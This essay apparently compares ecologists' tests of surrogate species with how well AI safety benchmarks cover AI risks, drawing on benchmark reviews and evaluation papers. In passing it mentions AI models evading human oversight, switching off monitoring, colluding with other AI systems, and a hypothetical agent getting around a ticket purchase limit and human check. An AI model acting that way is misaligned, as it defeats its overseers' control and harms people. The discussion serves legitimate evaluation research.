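Several of the replies defend surrogates by proposing a better way to choose them. In 1997 Lambeck suggested that planners use a group of "focal species", each of which sets the requirements for a different feature of the landscape. In 2002 Lindenmayer and colleagues, citing Andelman and Fagan among others, criticised this approach partly because species do not all respond alike to changes in a landscape. According to the US Fish and Wildlife Service, Lambeck answered that his method never assumed they did. It uses several species because different threats affect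 different species.

A set of big carnivores may contain five animals with much the same needs, so that the fifth adds little to the first four. A set chosen to cover different needs is more likely to beat a random one. On islands in the Great Lakes basin, Hager, Gorman and Nudds found that reserves selected with groups of umbrella species contained more species than reserves selected with single umbrella species. Nicholson and colleagues (2013) modelled extinctions instead of counting which species were present. Reserves planned for three focal species did as well as reserves planned for all ten species in the model. But because there were only ten species, and most could live in every type of habitat, they warned against assuming that the result would hold for larger and more varied groups.

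Wiens (2008) instead proposed a "surrogate zone", a set of circumstances in which the approach may work, and used the Interior Columbia Basin as an example.

Later tests of single umbrella species support the idea that circumstances matter. Roberge lists eight tests from 2003 to 2006 in which researchers chose the species mainly for its large territory, and classes three as effective, three as ineffective and two as limited. The northern spotted owl worked as an umbrella for land molluscs and salamanders in the western United States, but the European otter did not work for birds, amphibians and molluscs in western France. In many of the successful studies, researchers had considered whether the umbrella species and the species it was meant to shelter needed the same habitat. However, the classes reflect Roberge's reading of each study's conclusions, and "effective" does not necessarily mean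 "better than random".

The choice of measure can also change the result. Grantham, Pressey and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of Biodiversity Surrogates for Conservation Planning*, applied five measures of effectiveness to surrogates in two well-surveyed regions. How well a surrogate performed depended on the measure, the region and the species it was supposed to represent. Andelman and Fagan's use of three databases guards against a result peculiar to one region, but not against one that depends on how they measured success. To make results easier to compare, later researchers have used a surrogacy score, which places random choice at 0 and the best possible choice at 1.

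### The same problem in AI testing

Like the planner with the puma, an AI developer that says its tests touch many kinds of risk may have done no better than random choice. Suppose there are 20 risks and each available test touches five of them at random. The chance that one test misses a given risk is 15 in 20, or 0.75, and the chance that four tests all miss it is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32. Four tests chosen at random would therefore touch about 68% of the risks on average, or between 13 and 14 of the 20. A developer whose four tests touched 13 risks would have done slightly worse than that average.

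Real tests are not spread so evenly across risks. If most of them cover the same few risks, a random selection will touch fewer risks in total, and 13 might be impressive. The developer can only find out by drawing random selections from a real pool of tests. The developer would also have to define "touch", because a suite with one question about fraud could count as touching fraud, just as a reserve with one toad could count as covering toads.

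## What reviews of hundreds of field studies found

Andelman and Fagan compared surrogate species with random ones in three databases. Other ecologists have run hundreds of tests elsewhere, and in 2022 Tälle and colleagues summarized the existing reviews of those tests. They found that the diversity of one group, such as birds, explains on average 13% of the variation in the diversity of other groups.

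They searched four databases of scientific literature for reviews that used empirical evidence to judge whether surrogates represent other species, or whether conservation work aimed at surrogates helps other species. Thirty-four reviews qualified. Thirteen were meta-analyses, each of which combined the numerical results of between 14 and 400 studies, and 21 were literature reviews, which mostly assess studies in words. Half of the 34 dealt with indicator species and ten with umbrella species. Reviews of the same subject tend to share some studies, so the 34 reviews are not fully independent evidence.

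The search covered only land species and comparisons at a single point in time. The results therefore concern whether a place with many birds also has many beetles, not whether the two rise and fall together over the years.

### Indicator groups and counts of genera

Eight of the meta-analyses measured how much of the diversity of other species an indicator group explained, and their results ranged from 11% to 26%. The 13% is an average that gives more weight to meta-analyses with more correlations. The average was 70% for counts of genera, families or other larger groups.

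The table converts these figures into correlations. Its last column shows how often a planner would pick the richer of two sites by choosing the one with the higher surrogate count. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The column's figures are based on the assumption that both counts follow bell-shaped distributions.

| Surrogate | Variance explained | Correlation | Chance of picking the richer site |
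|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator group, lowest | 11% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Indicator group, average | 13% | 0.36 | 62% |
| Indicator group, highest | 26% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Genera or families, lowest | 56% | 0.75 | 77% |
| Genera or families, average | 70% | 0.84 | 82% |
| Genera or families, highest | 84% | 0.92 | 87% |

A planner who relied on an average indicator group would do better than chance but would still choose the poorer site almost four times in ten.

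Individual indicators vary a great deal around this average. Westgate, Barton and colleagues (2014), in *Global meta-analysis reveals low consistency of biodiversity congruence relationships*, collected 742 correlations between the numbers of species in two groups. The mean was 0.35, but the standard deviation was 0.36, and about one correlation in six was zero or negative. With a negative correlation, the planner would do better to pick the site with the lower count. The size of the study area, latitude, elevation and how closely the two groups were related left 85% of the variation unexplained, so it is hard to predict whether a particular indicator will work well.

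A group's popularity as an indicator is little guide to how well it works. Beetles were the most studied group in that collection, with 198 correlations, but ranked seventh of 13 groups by average correlation. Flies ranked first, at 0.50, with only 50 correlations. Tälle and colleagues also found no clear evidence that surrogates chosen by experts did better than random ones, and they found weak correlations even in meta-analyses of groups that researchers had expected to be good indicators. This agrees with Andelman and Fagan's finding but rests on much broader evidence.

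The result for genera and families is much stronger, but it comes from only two meta-analyses, one at 56% and the other at 84%. It is also partly arithmetic, because every genus contains at least one species, so a site with 40 genera has at least 40 species. Rosser (2017) concluded that higher groups can be expected to predict the number of species well when each contains very few species, and that otherwise chance may strongly affect how well they predict it. But when each genus has only one or two species, counting genera saves little work over counting species. Counting families saves more, although the correlation weakens as the groups get larger.

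Two of the literature reviews warned against this method when groups are based on tradition or chosen characteristics instead of common descent. Categories of AI risk are also based on tradition or chosen characteristics, so the 70% gives a developer little reason to expect that they can test one risk in each category and infer the rest.

### The surrogacy score

A correlation doesn't tell a planner how many species a reserve would protect. Rodrigues and Brooks (2007) therefore reviewed 575 tests using the surrogacy score, which ecologists call the species accumulation index:

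score = (S − R) / (O − R)

S is the number of species in the sites a planner chooses using the surrogate. R is the number of species in an equal number of sites chosen at random, and O is the most species that an equal number of sites could contain. Beier and Albuquerque (2016), in *Evaluating β Diversity as a Surrogate for Species Representation at Fine Scale*, estimated R by having a computer choose sites at random 1,000 times and averaging the species counts. Finding O requires knowing where all the species in the test live, so researchers can calculate the score only for well-surveyed groups and places.

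Because the random choice here is of land, the score supplies the comparison that Andelman and Fagan's study lacked.

Suppose a planner can protect ten sites. The best ten would contain all 100 of a region's species, ten random sites would contain 60, and the ten chosen with the surrogate contain 65. The score is (65 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.125. Using the surrogate therefore achieved only an eighth of the possible improvement over random choice, even though the chosen sites contain 65% of the species. If they had contained 52 species, the score would have been −0.2, and the planner would have done better to choose at random.

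Rodrigues and Brooks obtained a result very close to this example, with a median score of 0.12 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.28). *Predicted rarity‐weighted richness, a new tool to prioritize sites for species representation* (Albuquerque and Beier, 2016) reports that the surrogates beat random choice in 59% of the tests and did no better or did worse in the other 41%.

A set of sites can score below zero, which means it represents species less well than random sites, which are a fair sample of the region. Albuquerque and Beier point out that this can happen with real networks of reserves, many of which are on infertile land that people had little other use for. A set of AI tests chosen partly because they are easy to run could score below zero for a similar reason.

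Interpreting the score also requires knowing how many species were gained. If random sites contain 95 of 100 species and the surrogate's sites contain 98, the score is 0.6 for a gain of three species. If random sites contain 20 of the 100 and the surrogate's sites contain 40, the score is 0.25 for a gain of 20 species.

Unlike a correlation, the score can change when the surrogate and the target swap places. Among the 104 scores that Westgate and colleagues collected from six articles, swapping them changed the score by 0.20 on average. In the most extreme case, mammals and dragonflies, the score was 0.57 in one direction and −0.44 in the other. Evidence that one group represents another is therefore not evidence of the reverse. The average of the 104 scores was 0.36, three times the median of 0.12 from Rodrigues and Brooks. Six articles are a small sample, but the difference is a reason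 not to treat 0.12 as a fixed value.

### How umbrella species can pass one test and fail another

Branton and Richardson (2011) reached a more favourable conclusion about umbrella species. They combined 15 published studies and compared sites where an umbrella species lived with sites where it did not. On average, the sites with the umbrella species had six more species of other kinds (95% interval 3.4 to 9.1).

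This can be true even if umbrella species are poor guides for choosing reserves. Suppose owls live in three of six woods. The three owl woods all contain the same 26 species. Each of the other three contains 20 species, ten that live in all six woods and ten that live only in that wood. Every owl wood therefore has six more species than any wood without owls. But a planner who can protect two woods faces the following choice.

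| Woods protected | Number of possible pairs | Species covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two with owls | 3 | 26 |
| One with owls and one without | 9 | 36 |
| Two without owls | 3 | 30 |

A random pair of woods covers about 33 species on average. The second owl wood adds no species to the first, so the planner who follows the owls does worse than random, and the surrogacy score is well below zero. If the owl woods differed more from one another, the score would rise above zero even if the gap of six species per wood stayed the same. Branton and Richardson measured how many species each site had, while Rodrigues and Brooks measured how many different species a whole set of sites contained.

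The six extra species don't show that protecting owls would help the others, because owls may live in larger or less disturbed woods.

The way planners use a surrogate can matter as much as which one they choose. *The Effectiveness of Surrogate Taxa for the Representation of Biodiversity* (Lewandowski, Noss and Parsons, 2010) reviewed tests of two methods for choosing sites. Picking the sites with the most surrogate species was effective in 25% of tests. The other method, complementarity, was effective in 50%, and it involves choosing each new site for what it adds to those already chosen. In the example, picking the richest woods would lead to two owl woods, while complementarity would lead to one of each kind.

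Ecologists still disagree about how to interpret such tests. In 2025 Micheletti and colleagues published a letter on reconciling opposite conclusions about umbrella species. According to TU Dresden's *Umbrella Species Concept Revisited* (2025), the letter explains how researchers can misinterpret such results and calls for more care with methods.

### One forest region, 120 verdicts

Grantham and colleagues used maps of land types, rather than species, as surrogates in north-eastern New South Wales. One map divided the land by rainfall, temperature, soil fertility and slope, and the other by forest type. They used each map to choose areas for protection, then checked how well those areas matched the needs of threatened mammals, birds, reptiles, frogs and plants, separately and together. Two maps, two neighbouring regions, five measures and six target groups gave 120 assessments. The map did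 significantly better than chance in 79 of them, but the results varied with the measure, the region and the target.

The map based on climate and soil was the better surrogate in 24 of 30 comparisons in the northern region, but the forest map was better in 20 of 30 in the southern region. The two regions have similar wildlife, land use and physical conditions, so a planner might reasonably have expected a result from one to hold in the other.

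The highest surrogacy scores differed even more. With one version of the score, the highest was 0.16 in the north and 0.58 in the south, and with another it was 0.12 and 0.70. Part of this difference probably came from the test itself. Protecting a set share of every land type on the climate and soil map took 11% of the available land in the north and 30% in the south, and larger reserves contain more species.

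The five measures also often gave different rankings of the combinations of map, region and target. Grantham and colleagues correlated the rankings from each pair of measures and found that only half of the ten correlations were statistically significant, with the lowest at about −0.1. A researcher who used only one measure could have published an honest result that was contradicted by another measure.

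Both maps worked better for plants and mammals than for frogs and reptiles. Frogs often depend on very specific conditions, including water for part of their lives, and neither map recorded these conditions well. The threatened frogs and reptiles also had smaller ranges on average than the mammals and birds, which makes them easier to miss.

Grantham and colleagues criticise Rodrigues and Brooks for using only one version of the score, which limited their analysis to 27 of several hundred studies. So the 0.12 is a typical result for one way of measuring success, and a new surrogate in a new region could easily score much higher or lower.

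### When surrogates do better

Surrogates tend to work better when they resemble the species they represent. The eight averages for indicator groups ranged from 11%, for plants as a guide to soil microbes, to 26%, for plants as a guide to the insects that eat them. Species that share food, habitat or enemies are more likely to respond in the same way to a change in their surroundings. But neighbouring species can only be so similar, because those with almost identical needs compete.

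Relatedness is a rougher guide. Several meta-analyses found stronger correlations between closer relatives, but Westgate and colleagues found no effect of relatedness when they compared groups as broad as beetles and flies. Perhaps species within such groups live so differently that we can't infer much about their needs from their common ancestry.

Correlations are also usually stronger over larger areas. Six of the seven meta-analyses that tested the effect of study area size found this, as did all three that tested the size of the individual sites within the area. A few factors such as climate affect the diversity of most groups across a continent, while a pond or a fallen tree in one valley may help one group and do nothing for another.

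Planners rarely make decisions for a whole continent. Tälle and colleagues suggest using surrogates at the scale of landscapes and regions as a compromise. But Westgate and colleagues found that correlations between numbers of species were generally low in areas of about 1,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, and higher in smaller and larger areas, so the suggested scales may be the ones where surrogates work worst.

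Using several groups also helps, because each responds to different habitats and pressures. Westgate and colleagues' later meta-analysis, *Optimal taxonomic groups for biodiversity assessment* (2017), compared 12 groups. With simple methods of combining the data, no single group was best at predicting both how many other species a site had and which ones. A combination of birds, mammals and vascular plants (most land plants other than mosses and their relatives) represented other species better than any one group, but using it requires surveying all three.

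The best results come from a case with all these advantages. *A global reptile assessment highlights shared conservation needs of tetrapods* (Cox, Young and colleagues, 2022) assessed the extinction risk of 10,196 reptile species and tested whether areas chosen for threatened birds, mammals and amphibians would also cover threatened reptiles. The three groups together scored 0.66 when the researchers divided the world into squares 50 kilometres across, and 0.76 when the squares were 100 kilometres across.

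This surprised Cox and colleagues, because many reptiles live in deserts and seemed likely to need protection in different places. But reptiles in forests are more at risk than those in dry habitats, and farming and logging also threaten forest birds and mammals. The surrogates worked less well when they gave priority to the species with the smallest ranges. No single group then scored above 0.40, and the three together scored 0.44 and 0.64. The threatened reptiles with the smallest ranges tend to live apart from other threatened animals, so a plan for birds and mammals is most likely to miss them.

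A recent study of forest birds in California's Sierra Nevada also used a set of surrogates. Technology Networks' *Monitoring Bird Species Can Provide Benefits for Other Species* reports that 95% of the other birds studied had a positive association with at least one of six surrogate species. With six surrogates, this test is easy to pass. If each association were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about 98% of birds would have at least one positive association by chance (1 − 0.5⁶). A stricter definition of "association" would make the test harder, but judging how well the surrogates were chosen would still require comparing the 95% with a random baseline.

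Another approach is to survey part of the target. Albuquerque and Beier imagined a planner with species lists for only some of the sites in a region. For each listed site, they added up the rarity of its species, counting a species found at four sites as a quarter and a species found at only one as one. They then trained a statistical model to predict this total for every site from freely available data on climate, vegetation and terrain, and ranked the sites by the prediction.

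Albuquerque and Beier tested this on six sets of records of plants or birds. The median surrogacy score was 0.39 with lists for 10% of the sites and 0.56 with lists for 20%. They compare these scores with the 0.12 from Rodrigues and Brooks, but the comparison favors their method because they used plants to predict plants and birds to predict birds. The comparison still suggests that a planner who cares about plants may get more from surveying plants at a tenth of the sites than from counting birds at all of them.

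### Keystones, flagships and the money saved

None of the 34 reviews tested whether conserving a keystone or flagship species benefits other species. The five on keystone species suggested beavers, prairie dogs, dung beetles and top predators as keystones, but did not test what happens to other species when these animals disappear. In one of the five, Lindenmayer and Westgate (2020) reported that about 75% of the studies that call a species a keystone offer no empirical evidence for it.

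The two reviews on flagship species examined how well these species attract attention and money, but not how much the money helped other species. A few individual studies have looked at what the money achieved, and Tälle and colleagues cite some in which funds raised for a flagship helped preserve other species.

The reviews also never compared the results of using a surrogate with the time and money it saved, even though people use surrogates mainly to save both. A surrogate that scores 0.12 may be worth using if the records already exist, but may be a waste if collecting them costs as much as surveying some of the target species directly.

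Researchers have started to study costs in Three-River-Source National Park, on the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau in China. *When to pair surrogate species* compares 435 options for the park, covering 29 mammal species and every possible pair of them, to work out when a second species is worth the extra cost.

Another study of the park, *Umbrella, keystone or flagship* (2025), ranks its mammals in each of the three roles and then combines the results. The snow leopard ranked first as a flagship, as a keystone and overall, but tenth as an umbrella. A manager who used the overall ranking to choose an umbrella species would pick the snow leopard, even though nine other species ranked higher in that role.

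## Which AI risks the published tests cover

Ecologists can calculate a surrogacy score only where they know every species in the test. Nobody has a complete list of AI risks, so the nearest substitute is a list of the risks people have written down. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of such risks, and it held 1,725 entries by March 2026. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024).

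For the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, researchers searched for documents that classify these risks and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 and stopped when software that ranks records by relevance indicated that the rest were unlikely to help. The search and later suggestions from experts yielded 74 documents. The researchers copied each document's risks into the database and sorted them by cause and by type of harm, using seven domains of harm divided into 24 subdomains.

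| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment of groups, hate speech |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data |
| Misinformation | 2 | False answers, loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Propaganda, weapons and cyberattack, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance on AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Inequality, concentration of power, pollution |
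| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals, unreliable systems |

The dangers listed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU fit into about five of the 24 subdomains. That count depends on how the risks are grouped. Cyberattacks and every kind of weapon share one subdomain, while discrimination and toxicity have three, so the count can make the lists look narrower than they are.

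The number of different risks is also lower than 1,725, because the 74 documents overlap and the database counts broad categories and their subcategories separately. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries from 43 documents, or 18 per document. The nine documents added in December 2025 brought about 200 more, or 22 per document. As the list nears completion, each new document should add fewer new risks. The number of entries per document hasn't fallen, but because the entries include repeats, this doesn't show whether the list is nearly complete.

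On average, a document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just two of the 74 documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting. The MIT AI Risk Repository team also had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the United States, and these two subdomains were again among the least covered. Rarely discussed risks aren't necessarily small, and the database doesn't record how likely or severe any of its risks are.

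### A list of severe risks for Africa

Slattery and colleagues left out documents not written in English and documents about a single place. The second rule would probably exclude *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a taxonomy of severe AI risks for African countries.

Ireri and colleagues' taxonomy differs from the developers' lists first in what counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's GDP but 150% of Kenya's. They instead set the threshold at 5% of a country's GDP, which is about $6.5 billion for Kenya. A disaster there could therefore be severe by their definition and still fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

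The same danger can also do more harm in one place than in another. Ireri and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, partly because public health systems there were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. Turning to AI, they note that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A model that gave safe advice in tests that assume a well-equipped hospital might give dangerous advice in a clinic that has no power and is a day's travel from the nearest doctor.

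This list also leaves out some risks. Ireri and colleagues include only sudden harms that would not have happened without advanced AI, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify. They also don't expect forms of AI misalignment unique to Africa, although unfamiliar conditions there might expose faults that exist everywhere.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies in the EU Code of Practice. By the paper's count, the six contain 194,955 questions, nearly 90% of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The others are TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common falsehoods; two tests of reasoning and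 common sense; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and tendencies each one tests. They used 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, one fewer of each than in the final Code. Three language models then labelled the same questions. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed most closely with the experts, so it labelled all 194,955 questions.

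Prandi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For example, if two labellers agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, which is usually considered good.

The Code names four large-scale risks but doesn't say which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves and then added up the questions for each risk. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

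| Risk | Questions | Coverage | What most of them test | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination and bias | 642 on manipulating people |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendencies to cause harm or break the law | 17 on CBRN weapons |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to break the law | 31 on cyberattack |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment | None on evading human oversight |

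The benchmarks also had no questions on whether a model can copy itself, improve itself or do AI research, or whether it tends to collude with other AI systems. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has assessed the Code's risks.

### Problems with the percentages

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate people, so the benchmarks cover manipulation about as thinly as they cover loss of control. Most of the other questions in the 88.2% are included because Prandi and colleagues treat hallucination as a component of manipulation and count any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. MMLU alone supplies 88,648 questions this way, but getting the date of a treaty wrong is not manipulation. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their method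 doesn't distinguish between not knowing an answer and making one up, yet they conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping.

The figure for CBRN weapons may also be too high. More than half of it comes from questions in Humanity's Last Exam that Gemini labelled as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is an odd description of an academic exam. Gemini gave this label to 1,852 of the exam's questions, the hallucination label to 1,852 and the unreliability label to 1,855, so it may have applied the three labels as a set. Without those questions, coverage of CBRN weapons falls from 1.7% to about 0.8%.

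The kappas don't rule out such mistakes, because they mainly reflect the common labels. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average. Even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten such questions, the experts would more likely than not have seen none.

TIB's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset* lists 15,908 questions in MMLU, but Prandi and colleagues count 115,700. The extra questions are probably training questions included in the download. If so, about half of the questions in their study are not part of the exam on which developers report scores.

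The choice of benchmarks matters more than any of this. Prandi and colleagues started from the benchmarks in developers' public documents, which are mostly tests of general ability. They list SecureBio, a biology test used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not include it in their six. They also left out confidential tests that developers run themselves or commission from groups such as METR, saying they wanted to know what developers could show the public. The zeros therefore apply only to those six benchmarks and don't show that nobody tests for evading oversight or self-replication.

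The number of questions is a poor measure of how well they test a risk. One exercise in which an AI agent has a real chance to switch off its monitoring could reveal more about loss of control than the 813 questions on misalignment, most of which ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

### Opposite gaps in public and private tests

Developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and automated research, which are nearly absent from the six public benchmarks. Each kind of test may therefore miss the risks that the other covers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of the gap in developers' tests. It compares 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, mostly from independent researchers, on their coverage of seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content,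 unequal performance, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one described in enough detail to understand. Developers averaged 0.77 and independent evaluators 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how they found the reports. They searched for independent work on each of the seven topics, so those reports nearly always evaluated at least one of them, but they included developers' reports simply for announcing a model. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

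The changes over time are harder to explain this way, because they compare developers only with other developers. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Developers had shown they could report this information, then mostly stopped. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

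Someone who reads only a developer's safety tests may therefore learn a lot about pathogens and little about bias, and the reverse may be true for academic benchmarks. Reading both would help but still leave gaps, such as the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Only 8% of developers' reports mention these conditions, and independent researchers rarely study them, since they depend on developers for the facts.

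Neither study measures which risks public and private tests cover together. Prandi and colleagues left out developers' private tests, and Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity. Measuring the combined coverage would require scoring public and private tests of the same models against one list of risks.

### Tests of risks that people already know about

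*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, published in January 2026, reviews 210 benchmarks designed specifically for safety. It sorts the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one covers and whether they understand how that risk arises.

It classes 170 of them, or 81%, as tests of predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts known to trick models into giving unsafe answers. Another 33 look for new examples of a known type of risk, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one works. Five test for problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models failing on data unlike their training data, which Ireri and colleagues worry about in African clinics.

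Only two of the 210 published tests look for risks that nobody has anticipated. In one, several models interact, and researchers watch for behaviour that a single model would not show, such as herding.

The 81% is partly due to automatic scoring, which requires a benchmark's designers to decide in advance what a bad answer looks like. Open-ended experiments and monitoring of models in use are better ways to find unforeseen risks, but much of this work would never appear in a review of benchmarks. Still, designers could at least say what their benchmarks leave out, and only 72 of the 210 in the review did so explicitly.

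Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. Of the 210, 166 rely mainly on a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. A pass rate doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request, either. In one calculation, the review multiplies the share of harmful requests that the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse by how common such requests were in a large collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the model would be expected to comply with about seven hateful requests and one self-harm request in every 100,000 queries.

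### A dashboard with one test for loss of control

Safety benchmarks cover weapons and cyberattack better than general exams do. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents a public website that grades 18 models on the EU Code's four risks. It uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, including requests for help with chemical weapons and with known hacking techniques. Public tests of these dangers therefore exist, although Prandi and colleagues found almost none in the six benchmarks they examined.

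The coverage is still uneven. The manipulation grade combines eleven tests, the cyberattack grade three, and the CBRN weapons grade two. The loss-of-control grade comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. A model could answer them all correctly and still act differently when given a real task and real tools.

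All four grades look alike on the website, so a visitor could easily give them equal weight. Users can expand each grade to see the tests behind it, but this may not be enough. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Emmerson and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on how a question is presented. They reworded each item, changed its tone, asked the model to reconsider, and placed the request in a realistic work setting with documents and a conversation history. They compared each model's average score with its worst-case score, which counts only the worst result for each item. The worst-case score was 15 to 37 points lower, depending on the model. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 49 and 36, respectively.

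Some drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely, it would average 90% but answer all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The drop still matters for misuse, because someone who is refused can rephrase the request and try again. The results for manipulation are less certain, because a human checker judged that only two thirds of the sampled items still tested the same harm after rewriting, compared with 92% for cyberattack.

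### Coverage within one scenario

A suite with a test for every risk could still miss most of the ways each risk might come about. *The Evals Gap* (2024), a post by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports that the developers, academics and government institutes it worked with shared this view. They believed that existing tests could only "spot-check" a given danger and covered few of its possible threat scenarios. Apollo based this account on conversations rather than a systematic survey.

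Apollo's November 2024 description is now partly out of date. Anthropic has since published the higher capability thresholds it was still working out then, and the EU has specified which capabilities could make a model a large-scale risk. This makes it clearer what evaluators should test, but the tests have not always kept up, as Anthropic found with automated research.

Writing more tests is slow, and a large suite can contain hidden faults. Apollo estimated that one good suite could take a small team several months. SWE-Bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems, included many that were unsolvable or poorly specified, and skilled engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a reliable version.

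If the ticket-buying agent from the first section can open accounts in four ways, get around the purchase limit in five and pay in three, it has 60 routes to the same harm (4 × 5 × 3). An evaluator who tries six of them has covered a tenth. Testing the 12 methods individually takes less work but could miss methods that succeed only in combination.

A better option is to test a step that every route requires. If the box office's website makes all buyers pass a check that they are human, and the agent never passes it, then all 60 routes are blocked, along with any others through the website. One test can then cover many scenarios, including some the evaluator never thought of. But this fails if the agent can get around the step, perhaps by telephoning the box office.

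### Whether evaluators can consider every threat

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a developer can use test results as evidence of safety only if several assumptions hold. One is that evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test could not succeed at the dangerous task. This would be false if, for example, an agent that failed the test could complete the task by making a phone call. They want regulators to require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications.

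Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the first assumption for misuse. Evaluators would only have to think of everything that a malicious person would think of, and they could bring in specialists to help. This would be harder if the malicious person worked for a well-funded government, and harder still for a model acting on its own, which might find possibilities that no human had. Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumption impossible to justify for future models of this kind.

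The requirement can't be met literally, because no one can prove that a list of threats is complete. Ireri and colleagues accept the same limit and aim for broader coverage instead. But a developer could estimate how many threats its list is missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch on one day and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Two teams could do something similar with threats. If one team lists 40 threats and another independently lists 30, with 20 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's threats. If it has also found half of all threats, there are 60 in total, and the two teams have listed 50 of them and missed ten.

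This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams will probably think of the obvious threats and miss the same obscure ones, especially if they have read the same safety frameworks. It also leaves out threats that only an AI system would discover. But it would give regulators a minimum figure for what is missing, which a list of threats alone does not.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators stop development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions, and they believe developers currently cannot justify many of them. Under a strict version of this rule, any developer that relied on tests to show that a highly autonomous model was safe would probably have to stop.

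## Whether results on one AI risk test predict results on another

A test suite that covers few risks can still distinguish weaker models from more dangerous ones if models that score low on hacking and biology would also score low on untested dangers. Researchers can now check whether low scores on some tests predict low scores on others, because they have scored many of the same models on dozens of public benchmarks. The results support this fairly well for capabilities but poorly for propensities.

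### The general capability factor

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They study this pattern with factor analysis, which measures the correlation between every pair of tests and then looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. AI researchers apply the same method to AI models' test scores.

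Suppose researchers test many models on coding, biology and honesty. Coding and biology scores correlate at 0.81, and honesty scores correlate at 0.27 with each of the other two. A single factor, general capability, could produce all three correlations. When two tests share only one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that factor. So if general capability correlates at 0.9 with coding, 0.9 with biology and 0.3 with honesty, then coding and biology will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and honesty will correlate with each of them at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

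In this example, a biology score explains 66% of the variation in coding scores (0.81²) but only 7% of the variation in honesty (0.27²). An evaluator who had run only the biology test could guess a model's coding score fairly well but would know almost nothing about its honesty, although more capable models are slightly more honest on average.

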